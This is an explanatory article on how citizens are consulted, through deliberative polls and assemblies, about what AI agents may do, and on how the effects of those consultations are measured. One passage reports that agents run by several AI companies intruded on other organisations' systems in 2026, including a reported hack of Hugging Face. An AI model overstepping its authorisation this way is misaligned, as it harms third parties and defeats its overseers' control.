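# Public deliberation on AI agents: how citizens are asked what agents may do, and what becomes of their answers

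## AI agents, public deliberation and the questions put to the public

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that answers questions and also plans and takes actions for a user, such as buying a product, booking a journey or sending a message. For now, developers mostly decide how far an agent may go before it stops and asks, through the way they build their products. Since 2024, Stanford University and several technology companies have also put this question to samples of ordinary people, who receive balanced information, talk in small groups, question experts and then give their views. Public authorities in the United States and Europe have used similar methods for related questions about AI. These methods are generally called public deliberation. Organisers seek considered opinion, the view a person holds after learning about a question and hearing the other side.

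### From chatbot to agent

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that computer scientists have used the word in different ways since the 1970s, and that leading developers still do. OpenAI defines agents by what the user gets, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by how the software works, as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use.

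For a public discussion, it is enough to contrast agents with chatbots. A chatbot produces text, and the user decides what to do with it. The law firm TLT, citing the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says an agent can pursue a higher-level goal, break it into steps, retrieve data from several sources and take actions, sometimes with limited human intervention. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about shoes, but an agent that buys the wrong pair has already spent the user's money.

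### One purchase, from request to return

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find running shoes in their size for under £100, to arrive by Friday. At each stage, the agent could ask the user, inform the user, or act alone.

1. The user has ordered two different sizes in the past. The agent can ask which is right, announce the size it will assume, or take the most recent one without a word.
2. To get a delivery date the agent has to give shops a postcode, and one shop offers a discount in exchange for an email address. The agent can ask before it shares either, list afterwards what it shared, or hand both over as it goes.
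3. Two pairs fit the request, one cheaper and one with far better reviews. The agent can put both in front of the user, pick one and explain why, or just pick.
4. At the checkout the agent can wait for the user to approve this basket at this price, send a notice that leaves a few minutes to cancel, or pay.
5. The shoes turn out to be too small. The agent can ask whether to return them, point out that the shop accepts returns, or send them back and order another pair.

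A developer can set each of these separately. For example, an agent might remember a shoe size without telling the user but still stop at the checkout. That stop is an approval step, a point where the agent must get the user's consent before an action becomes final.

Engineers have already had to turn such choices into code. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical specification for purchases by agents, has one procedure for when the user is present and another for when the user has left. AP2's *Life of a Transaction* sets out the first, in which the user may link the agent to a digital wallet and then gives it a shopping task. The agent deals with one or more merchants and assembles a cart, the user authorises the items, and the merchant signs the final version. In the second procedure, the user delegates the task and leaves the session. The agent fills the cart, and the merchant issues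 a signed checkout and requires a mandate, which is a tamper-evident, cryptographically signed record of what the user has authorised. The agent then supplies a mandate that the user granted earlier and whose limits cover the purchase.

The user consents in both cases, but to different things. An earlier version of the protocol used the term "Cart Mandate" for approval of one exact cart and "Intent Mandate" for authority the user gives in advance, within set conditions. A poll respondent who says agents should "get approval" before they spend money could mean either.

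### What "how much autonomy" contains

Autonomy here means how much an agent does without a person approving, watching or being able to undo it. Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver is consulted only when the agent is stuck or needs approval, and an observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

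Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. If this is right, developers can limit an agent's autonomy even as its capability grows, and the public can have a view on whether they should, rather than only welcoming or regretting the result.

A single scale still combines several questions. One is which tasks an agent may take on, since a person who would let it buy shoes might not let it handle a prescription or a pension. Another is whose approval counts. The shopper's presumably does, but that of the parent or employer whose card is used may count too. Feng and colleagues define a user as any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request, so an "approver" on their scale could itself be software.

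Disclosure covers both what the agent tells its user and whether the other people it deals with know that it is an agent. The CMA has advised businesses to tell customers when they use one, particularly where it might surprise them, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports. An agent's memory may hold something as harmless as a shoe size, but its record of past orders may also reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Some actions, such as buying shoes, are easy to undo, but a message cannot be unsent once the recipient has read it. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI across many countries, distinguishes between an agent acting for a person and an agent acting as that person. An agent ordering shoes is mostly acting for the user, while one writing to a friend in the user's own voice is acting as the user. The organisation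 expects the line between the two to blur.

The last question is who pays for errors. Under CMA guidance of 9 March 2026, consumer law applies to the conduct of an agent that a business deploys in the same way as to a person's (HSF Kramer, 2026). The business is responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built it. A shopper whose own agent buys the wrong thing is in a different position. Under AP2, the signed mandates for checkout and payment can serve as evidence in a dispute about what the user authorised, but they do not determine who bears the loss.

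One of these answers does not necessarily predict the others. Someone may be happy for an agent to buy shoes unsupervised but object strongly to it remembering the order, so a designer would learn very little from a single percentage "in favour of autonomous agents".

### Trust conditions, trust and trustworthiness

Much of what people say in deliberations about agents is a conditional yes. A trust condition is a safeguard or circumstance under which people say they would accept an agent acting. Approval before payment is one example, and a guaranteed refund could be another.

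Everyday trust is a feeling of confidence, and it can rest on poor grounds, such as a friendly tone or a run of good luck. Trustworthiness is a fact about the system, such as whether it stops at the checkout every time, even when a web page tries to trick it. A vote cannot establish that; it takes testing of a decent standard. At a Harvard panel covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026), Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council said that an evaluation nobody has validated or audited is "just a marketing stunt". The Collective Intelligence Project, summing up one of its consultations in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, describes trust for most participants as the ability to correct and recover, which is much closer to a condition to be met than to a feeling.

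Developers can also formally meet a condition without achieving its purpose. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, in which users who have stopped paying attention approve whatever appears, and they point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do. When members of the public ask for approval steps, they say what they would accept, but researchers have to observe users to find out whether they read the screen before they press "yes".

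### Ways of asking the public

Four methods recur in this field, and the differences between them matter when their results disagree.

Deliberative polls and citizens' panels or assemblies both rely on a mini-public, a small group chosen to resemble a population and brought together to deliberate. A deliberative poll surveys a sample before and after briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts, ideally with a comparison group that does not deliberate. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) recounts that James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in the United Kingdom in 1994. A citizens' panel or assembly meets over several days and writes its own recommendations. Panels usually fill their seats by sortition, a lottery that organisers balance by characteristics such as age, sex, education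 and region. In an online dialogue, more people take part, answering questions on a platform and reacting to one another's answers with little or no briefing. An ordinary survey records the opinions people already hold.

| Method | Who takes part | For how long | Who sets the agenda | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | A representative sample, usually some hundreds | Several hours online, or a weekend in person | The organiser, often with a sponsor | Answers to the same questions before and after |
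| Citizens' panel or assembly | A mini-public of some dozens to about 150 | Several days, often spread over weeks or months | Usually a public authority, with members drafting the proposals | Written recommendations |
| Online dialogue | Often a thousand people or more | Usually one online session | The organiser | Levels of agreement, and participants' own words |
| Ordinary survey | Often one or two thousand respondents | Minutes | The pollster or its client | Percentages with a margin of error |

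Since 2022, Meta and Stanford have run deliberative polls called Community Forums. Meta picks the topic, looking for one that is significant, difficult and broad, and Stanford and outside experts help to write the educational material. Participants talk in groups of eight to ten, where they can raise whatever they like, and the organisers pass on the main themes. The published percentages, however, are based on participants' answers to questions they did not write.

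Members of a citizens' assembly have more control over what gets written than poll respondents do. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. About 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 EU states met for three sessions and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, with AI among the topics, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Such recommendations are harder to compare across countries than poll answers, but they are also harder to dismiss as a product of the questionnaire.

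### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Over several months of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that agents they operated had intruded on other organisations' systems. In the summer, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform and library for AI developers. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports these incidents alongside five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a more moderate pace of development, and the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. In September the political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed giving the decision on pace to a citizens' assembly representative of humanity's diversity and independent of both governments and the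 leading laboratories.

The agents in these incidents were very different from a shopping assistant, and an approval step at a checkout would not have stopped them. But the shoe purchase raises the same problem of an agent going beyond what anyone authorised. Participants in the 2024 and 2025 deliberations gave their answers before these disclosures and might not answer the same way now.

### The main deliberations, in order

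Three of the exercises below dealt directly with AI agents: Meta's forum of October 2024, the Global Dialogues round of 2025 and the industry-wide forum of November 2025. Stanford plans to hold a second industry-wide forum, also on AI agents, later in 2026. The other exercises covered different subjects, including climate misinformation, harassment in virtual worlds, generative AI, automated decisions and wearable devices.

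- 2022: Meta tries out the method on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries. A forum on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds follows, with more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries.
- October 2023: Meta and Stanford convene 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on the principles that should guide generative AI.
- October 2024: the next forum brings together 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discuss how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact.
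- 2025: the Collective Intelligence Project devotes the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, an online dialogue with more than a thousand participants, to agents.
- October 2025: Stanford holds a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* specifies that the act covers predictive, decision-making algorithms and not generative AI.
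- November 2025: 503 people in the United States and India take part in the first industry-wide forum on AI agents. Stanford runs it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, as described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.
- November 2025: Meta and Stanford also hold forums on AI wearables such as smart glasses, with 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) publishes the US report the following June.
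- May 2026: California opens an online survey on the economic effects of AI to all its residents and schedules video discussions among a random, representative group for June, as a contributor explains in the Los Angeles Times' *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026).
- By autumn 2026: the Snohomish County assembly has approved its recommendations.
- Later in 2026: Stanford plans a second industry-wide forum on agents, with more companies and a wider range of topics.

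## The argument that deliberated opinion is a better guide, and the objections

A company can survey people on whether they would let an agent pay without asking, and have answers within days. But Fishkin argues in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that most people have thought little about most policy questions, so ordinary surveys on them collect weak opinions and some that respondents invent on the spot. In his view, a representative sample given good information and time to talk will show what the whole public would think under the same conditions, and that hypothetical opinion has a better claim to guide decisions than the one people happen to hold.

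The argument for deliberated opinion arose in debates about public policy, decades before anyone sold AI agents. It applies to AI agents only if certain assumptions about the agents and the people deliberating about them are true.

### Little thought and weak opinions

Fishkin attributes the lack of thought to what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. One person's vote or opinion makes no appreciable difference to the outcome, so people with busy lives have little reason to study the details. Luskin, in *Deliberative Polling*, adds that people rarely talk about politics, and when they do, they talk with others who share their views.

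Downs's explanation for why voters stay uninformed applies to only some questions about agents. Someone who gives an agent their card number bears the consequences, and so has a reason to learn that a voter lacks. Their ignorance about their own checkout settings should fade with use. But the explanation fits well when the question is whether everyone's agents should have to identify themselves to strangers, because the same shopper gains almost nothing from studying it.

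Scholars have long disputed what surveys measure when they question people in this state. The political scientist Philip Converse wrote of "nonattitudes", answers with no real opinion behind them. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, think "minimal attitudes" is often a more accurate term. They cite how far opinion moves once people learn more. In their deliberative polls, the sample's average answer shifted by a statistically significant amount on well over half of the policy questions. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the share of participants who understood how a prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%, and support for the proposal grew by 16%. Before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro, voting intentions hardly changed. Fishkin and Luskin presume that Danes already knew the subject well after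 six earlier referendums on Europe.

AI agents look more like the Australian case, so a survey on them probably contains a lot of guesswork, but it will also contain firm opinions. A person who has never used an agent may have a settled view about anyone else spending their money, or about companies keeping a record of what they buy. If people change their answers after a briefing, that does not prove they were guessing before, because a good argument can also change a firm opinion.

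Some political scientists reply that people can get by without much information because they can follow a party or an organisation they trust. Fishkin and Luskin answer that if these shortcuts worked, deliberation would change people's opinions very little. People also have fewer such shortcuts on questions about agents. Party loyalty, for example, is not much help in deciding whether an agent should wait for approval before completing a purchase.

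### What the public would think

Fishkin's "good conditions" are balanced evidence, time for discussion and answers to questions, which a deliberative poll is designed to provide. He does not expect participants to become experts. His example of an unfamiliar technology is gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The physicist Saul Perlmutter had students at Berkeley deliberate on whether to release gene drives against mosquitoes. Mosquitoes kill more than 700,000 people a year by some estimates, but eliminating them could deprive other species of food, and modified insects would cross borders.

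Fishkin concedes that a subject like this takes some scientific literacy and that the risks are hard to assess. He replies that the same was true of the deliberative polls that Japan held in 2012 on its energy supply, after the Fukushima disaster, and that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Someone has to decide in such cases, even if the experts aren't confident.

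People can try agents for themselves, which they cannot do with gene drives or reactors, so good conditions for judging an agent should arguably include using one for a few weeks. A participant who has only read about approval steps may like the idea of confirming every purchase, but may feel differently after the fortieth confirmation. A weekend of discussion cannot give participants that experience, although it can include people who have it.

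The facts also go out of date. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as a benchmark for chatbots' influence on people's opinions. They left out questions on immigration because the relevant information had changed within a few years, and they warn that polls on AI may date especially quickly. What the public would think about agents under good conditions therefore depends on when it is asked and what agents exist at the time.

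### Why experts cannot simply decide

Even if a deliberative poll does show what the public would think, a developer might prefer to ask its engineers. Fishkin answers that experts can estimate consequences but have no special authority over values. An engineer can work out how often an agent will buy the wrong shoes, but has no special authority to say how many interruptions it is worth to avoid one wrong pair. If nobody asks the public, the engineer's own preference will decide. Cost-benefit analysis does not avoid the problem, in Fishkin's view, because it approximates utilitarianism, which is itself a contested view of what matters. Surveying people on general values such as privacy and convenience does not help much either, because it does not show how much of one they would give up to get more of the other.

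Fishkin and Luskin conclude that considered opinion has "some recommending force" for policymakers and, conditionally, for other citizens. This is a fairly modest claim, and it needs a further qualification for agents. A country needs one energy policy, but a developer can let each user decide when the agent must ask permission. Where that is possible, the public doesn't need to agree. Its collective view matters most for the defaults people rarely change, for any minimum safeguards users cannot switch off, and for how agents treat people who never chose to use one.

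### Information, legitimacy and discovery

Organisations want several things from a deliberation, and the argument does not support all of them equally.

The least demanding use of deliberated opinion is as information about preferences. A designer needs to know both what people think now and what they would think after a briefing. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) assigns the first to ordinary polls and the second to deliberative polls. People who open a shopping app have not read a briefing booklet, and if a well-considered safeguard baffles them, they will look for a way to turn it off. The difference between the two polls' results suggests how much explanation the safeguard will need.

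Treating the result as a source of legitimacy means claiming that a decision deserves acceptance because a deliberating sample supported it. Besides an accurate poll, this requires that the people affected have some reason to let the sample speak for them, and that the organisation was willing to accept a different answer. Fishkin believes that broad deliberation can lead to public trust and legitimacy even where the risks remain uncertain. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) are more cautious in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, which is mainly about AI tools that summarise public opinion. (Revel now works at Meta.) They would use such summaries as a compass to show possible directions, and they warn against making them binding.

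Discovery means finding reasons and safeguards that nobody had listed. The sample hardly needs to be representative for this, because designers can judge an idea on its merits even if only one participant thought of it. For example, a participant might point out that an agent should never message a former partner without asking. But designers will only hear of this safeguard if someone reads the transcripts, since the tabulated results cover only what the questionnaire asked about.

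### Confident speakers and drifting groups

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders drew largely on jury research to argue that public discussion favors people who are already advantaged. Fishkin and Luskin reply that deliberative polls differ from juries. Trained moderators restrain the talkative and encourage the shy, the group does not have to reach a verdict, and participants give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire. Fishkin and Luskin found almost no relationship between participants' changes of opinion and their education or other social characteristics. Large majorities of participants also said that the discussion was not dominated by a few people.

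This evidence is weaker than it looks, because education would also explain none of the change if everyone in a group moved towards the most confident speaker, regardless of their own education. A better test is whether groups move towards their more privileged members' initial opinions. Fishkin and Luskin had not yet run this test in 2005, but later analyses of American deliberative polls found no consistent movement towards the initial views of men, white participants or people with higher incomes.

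In a discussion of AI agents, status may come instead from experience with them. If one member of the group uses agents at work, the others may treat whatever that person says as fact. A moderator can stop that person from talking too long, but it takes an expert to correct a confident mistake about what agents can do. The sessions with experts therefore matter more for this subject than for subjects everybody has some experience with.

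The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different worry, that a group leaning one way before a discussion will lean further that way afterwards. He called this the "law of group polarization". The group's members hear more arguments for the popular side and adjust their views to fit in. A group that began mildly in favour of approval steps would end up strongly in favour, whatever their merits.

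In the deliberative polls that Fishkin and Luskin analysed, about half of the small groups became more extreme. They report that Sunstein has acknowledged that these data do not support his law of group polarization. They explain the result by arguing that the briefing and the moderators supply arguments that a one-sided group would miss. The Danish poll on the euro offers some support for this explanation, though it is a single case. In the weeks before the event, supporters and opponents each learned mainly facts that suited their own side, and during the weekend they learned the facts they had avoided.

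Hewitt and colleagues report more recent figures from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, one of them Meta's forum on generative AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, and opinion as a whole became less spread out. This counts against the fear that deliberation drives the parties apart. It is weaker evidence about Sunstein's small groups. Because organisers assign people to groups at random, most groups start out leaning the same way as the whole sample. If they all moved further in that direction, opinion could become both less spread out and more extreme.

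Looking at who changed their minds can help distinguish persuasion from group pressure. Fishkin and Luskin found that the participants who knew most at the end accounted for a disproportionate share of the overall change, which is what one would expect if people were learning but not if they were only conforming. A deliberation on agents can run the same check if its questionnaire tests what participants know as well as what they want.

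### Who writes the options

In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) objects that deliberative polls do not let participants help construct the proposals, and he calls the method an interactive survey. Hewitt and colleagues, who defend the method, admit that experts still select what goes into the briefing and that nobody can select it from a "view from nowhere".

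Fishkin would have an advisory board whose members hold opposing views check both the briefing and the proposals, and he would let the groups put their own questions to competing experts. These steps help prevent a slanted presentation of the options, but they do less to reveal a missing option. A board could confirm that the briefing gives fair arguments for and against requiring approval before payment, without anyone noticing that the questionnaire never asks whether the developer should refund mistaken purchases. The risk is greater when a company with an interest in the answer chooses the topic.

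Organisers still have good reason to fix the options. They can measure a change in opinion only if participants answer the same questions before and after deliberating, and concrete proposals make participants face trade-offs. But organisers could first ask an open group to suggest safeguards, then put the resulting list to a larger sample.

A complete list would still leave a choice about how to count. Revel and Pénigaud argue that the collective will is indeterminate, because reasonable procedures can draw different results from the same opinions. They illustrate this with seven voters and three candidates. Suppose instead that seven participants rank three rules for the checkout:

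| Number of participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Approval before payment | Time to cancel | Payment without notice |
| 2 | Time to cancel | Payment without notice | Approval before payment |
| 1 | Payment without notice | Time to cancel | Approval before payment |

If the organiser counts only first choices, approval before payment wins with four of the seven. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, time to cancel wins by nine points to eight.

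More deliberation would not necessarily make the two ways of counting agree. Fishkin and Luskin report that deliberation tends to make preferences more "single-peaked", meaning that people come to see the options as lying along one line, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Majority votes are then less likely to cycle, with each option losing to another. But the seven participants already agree on the line, which runs from most control to least, and the two ways of counting still produce different winners. An organiser who announces the counting rule in advance at least cannot choose it to suit the result.

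### Why anyone else should go along

The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why people who did not take part in a deliberation should accept its result. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2019), she argues that citizens should be able to endorse the laws and policies they live under, and she rejects arrangements that ask them for "blind deference" to the judgement of others. Lafont points out that deliberation makes participants less like the rest of the public, since they now know and think things that others do not. This weakens the usual reason for accepting the result, which is that participants are ordinary people like everyone else. Participants also still disagree after hearing the same experts and reading the same briefing, so outsiders cannot assume that they would have joined the majority.

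Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that there are many positions between these extremes. People who follow a doctor's advice because they judge that the doctor probably knows better are still using their own judgement. His example is the Australian deliberative poll, where many participants arrived wanting to elect a president directly and opposed to letting Parliament choose one by a two-thirds majority. They changed their minds when they realised that only political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party politician. A viewer who saw this on television could reasonably follow them. Goodin adds that the argument works only for people who accept it themselves and gives nobody a right to demand that others defer.

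The Australian viewer could consider a reason as well as a percentage. If a company announces only that most participants wanted a certain limit on agents, users learn that other people want it, but not why. If the company also publishes the arguments that changed people's minds, and those that failed to persuade the minority, users can decide whether they share the values behind the result. Goodin's reply therefore supports using deliberative polls to advise the public if organisers publish the reasons. It does not justify a developer in overruling users who have read the reasons and disagree.

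### Majorities and the rights of minorities

A majority can deliberate well and still want something that would wrong a minority. Fishkin supplies part of this objection when he cites the philosopher John Rawls against cost-benefit analysis. Rawls argued that a just arrangement may need to protect those with the smallest share even when another arrangement would produce a larger total. The same point applies to counting opinions.

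A blind shopper might use an agent because checkout pages work badly with a screen reader. A majority may reasonably want a detailed approval screen before every payment, but that screen could bring back the obstacle the agent had removed. Deliberation helps if someone raises the problem. But a group that makes up 1% of the population will have about five members in a representative sample of 500. If the sample splits into 50 groups of ten, at least 45 won't include any of those five people.

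Organisers can invite such people as experts or recruit more of them than their share of the population, though they then need to correct the overall percentages. Developers can make many settings adjustable, so that the shopper can replace the screen with a spoken summary. Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Even if most people are content for agents to record conversations with whoever they contact, a person who objects has not consented. The majority view after deliberation can help to choose between permissible rules, but laws and rights determine which rules are permissible.

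### When people want a safeguard that does not work

A problem specific to questions of design is that participants may weigh every argument carefully and still favour a safeguard that turns out to do very little. Fishkin separates questions of public will, such as whether something should happen, from questions of fact, such as whether it would. He allows that an expert panel may deserve more weight than a group of citizens on the facts. The proposal "Agents should get approval before they pay" involves both kinds of question, because most people who support it also believe that approval would prevent mistakes, which is a question of fact.

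Whether a participant supports an approval step can depend on how well she believes it works, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose she puts the money and trouble lost to a wrong purchase at £80, and the nuisance of each approval at £1. If she believes that approval cuts the chance of a wrong purchase from 5% to 1%, the step is worth £80 × 0.04, or £3.20 per purchase, to her, and she supports it. Now suppose tests show that users approve most baskets without reading them, the rubber-stamping that worries Feng and colleagues, so the chance only falls to 4%. The step is then worth £80 × 0.01, or 80p, which is less than the nuisance, so by her own reckoning she should oppose it even though her values haven't changed.

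Deliberation can even make the problem worse. Fishkin and Luskin found that after deliberating, people's policy opinions tend to follow more closely from their values and their beliefs about the facts. This is normally good, but if the briefing is based on the mistaken assumption that approval steps work, participants who reason well from it will all rely on that mistake and support approval steps more consistently.

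Organisers can guard against this in the questionnaire. Fishkin recommends including questions that help explain why people support or oppose each proposal. For agents, organisers could ask participants how much protection they expect from a safeguard, how much interruption they would tolerate for it, and whether they would still want it if it caught only a few errors. Engineers could then test designs against what people hope to achieve, and might find that a spending limit or a guaranteed refund offers more protection for the same interruption.

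Some people will want the approval step even if it catches few mistakes. They may feel that nobody should spend their money without asking, however good the purchase, just as they would object if a friend signed a contract for them on excellent terms. A percentage in favour of approval doesn't show how many people hold this view and how many expect the step to stop mistakes. A developer who replaced the step with a refund would satisfy only those who were worried about mistakes.

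## How a deliberative poll is run and how its effect is measured

Two reports from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab describe deliberative polls on AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the October 2023 forum on chatbots, which ran separately in four countries. The lab's June 2026 report covers the American forum on AI wearables. The two forums followed nearly the same procedure, but only the 2024 report shows how much opinion changed among people who did not take part.

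### Recruiting deliberators and controls

In 2023 the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would join a series of online discussions. About a third, 5,476 people, were interested. YouGov invited 3,974 of them to the discussions and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer the same surveys at the same times but not deliberate. 1,545 people deliberated, and 1,108 people in the control group completed the second survey.

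Drawing both groups from people who agreed to take part is a sensible precaution. People who will give up a weekend to talk about chatbots probably differ from those who won't, and if only the deliberators were volunteers, that difference could be mistaken for an effect of deliberation. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyse this forum together with the 2022 forum on virtual worlds, and report that people were assigned to the groups at random.

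YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys. For a 2021 poll on climate and energy, the research organisation NORC used a panel built by random selection. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that NORC drew two separate samples, which produced 962 deliberators and 661 controls. A randomly selected panel doesn't depend on who signs up for surveys, but it still depends on who agrees when asked.

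YouGov then weighted the answers so that each sample matched its country's mix of age, gender and education. For example, if people without a degree make up 60% of a country but 40% of the sample, each of their answers counts one and a half times. The software uses a procedure called raking, which adjusts one characteristic after another until all of them match, because correcting for education can make the age mix less accurate.

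Weights correct only for the characteristics they include. About 60% of the 2023 participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, possibly a higher share than in the general population, since they had volunteered for online discussions. Chang and colleagues call their weighted results "generalizable to the general population", but the method can't support a claim that strong.

### The first survey and the briefing

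Participants answer the first survey before they see any briefing materials. They rate each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), or say they have no opinion.

An advisory committee vets the briefing materials, which explain the subject and list arguments for and against each proposal. In a forum on agents, one proposal might be that an agent should wait for approval before it pays. The argument for it might be that approval catches unwanted purchases, and the argument against it that constant requests defeat the purpose of having an agent. The 2023 agenda had 38 proposals. The organisers also provided the briefing as videos. In 2025 they added a chatbot that answered questions only from the briefing materials, and 56.5% of the American participants used it.

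This kind of chatbot can explain the briefing but cannot add arguments that are missing from it. The experts at the event could add them, but many of those experts come from the same advisory committee, so anything the committee does not know might be missing from both the briefing and the experts' answers.

The lab also tests what participants learn. In the wearables forum, the share who could pick the correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could define a "hallucination", a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, rose from 38% to 55%. Only 13% knew afterward what kind of data language models use, hardly more than before. Participants learned the terms better than they learned how the models work. That may be enough to decide whether glasses should record strangers, but judging whether an approval step would stop an agent tricked by a web page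 also requires some understanding of how the models work.

### Video groups without a human moderator

Participants then join video groups of about ten, assigned at random, on Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that training thousands of human moderators for online events would be too hard. The platform's software does the routine parts of moderating instead. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets up to 45 seconds per turn.

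The software also takes the group through the agenda, showing each proposal with its arguments, but the members vote on when to move on and decide whether they have covered the arguments on both sides. For this reason, *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the platform as "AI-assisted" rather than saying that AI runs the discussion. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology, the platform also asks the group to confirm a report of toxic behaviour before acting on it.

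Participants who have not spoken for three minutes get a prompt on their screen. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes several versions. One addresses the person by name, another asks what someone who disagrees would say, and a third points to the listed argument that, by the software's estimate, the group has discussed least. If nobody speaks for 30 seconds, everyone gets a prompt. Since 2022, the platform has randomly skipped some individual prompts, typically 15%, so researchers can compare what people do with and without a prompt.

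Over 90% of American participants in the wearables forum agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to take part. But in transcripts from a 2021 event with 38 American colleges and universities, Goyal and colleagues found that on average 28% of a group said nothing about a given proposal. In the wearables forum, 20% of participants also agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have been thinking of the prompts about neglected arguments, which steer the conversation, even if only towards balance.

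### Questions for the experts and the second survey

Near the end of each discussion, members draft, edit and rank questions for a panel of experts with competing views. The platform helps each group choose its two most important questions, and the experts answer in a plenary session with all the groups. Over a weekend in 2023, participants alternated between these sessions and group discussions, with up to four discussions each.

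In the plenary, participants can ask about points the organisers left out. The answers may change how they rate the existing proposals, but the second survey, which follows the final plenary, only repeats the questions from the first.

### Subtracting the control group's change

People change their answers between two surveys even if nobody briefs them. They may have read the news, thought about the question again, or chosen a 6 where they might as easily have chosen a 7. Goyal and colleagues measured how often two people swap places between surveys, so that the one who was more favourable becomes the less favourable. Their figures for the 2023 forum imply that, on a typical question, roughly 31% of all pairs of controls swapped places, compared with roughly 34% of pairs of deliberators. Deliberation increased swapping on 41 of 44 questions, but most of the swaps would have happened without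 it.

Strong opinions also soften without any discussion. Someone who impulsively answers 10, the top of the scale, can only repeat that answer or give a lower one, so extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones. This is called regression to the mean. Goyal and colleagues measured it as the correlation between people's starting positions and their movement back towards the average. In 2023 the correlation was 0.53 for the controls and 0.56 for the deliberators. A researcher who looked only at the deliberators might attribute all of the softening to the discussion.

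The difference-in-differences method removes this background change by subtracting the controls' movement from the deliberators':

effect = (deliberators after − deliberators before) − (controls after − controls before)

In the table below, the first row is an invented example. The other two come from the German part of the 2023 forum.

| Proposal | Deliberators | Controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
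| Invented: an agent should wait for approval before it pays | 6.0 to 6.8 (+0.8) | 6.1 to 6.3 (+0.2) | +0.6 |
| Germany: chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 2.76 to 2.07 (−0.69) | 3.53 to 3.02 (−0.50) | −0.19 |
| Germany: chatbots should draw mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 5.32 to 5.80 (+0.48) | 6.02 to 5.49 (−0.53) | +1.01 |

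German deliberators turned against the humanlike chatbots by 0.69 points, a highly significant change. But Germans who had only filled in two questionnaires also turned against them, by 0.50 points. Nearly three quarters of the deliberators' movement was therefore background change, compared with a quarter in the invented example, and the remaining effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

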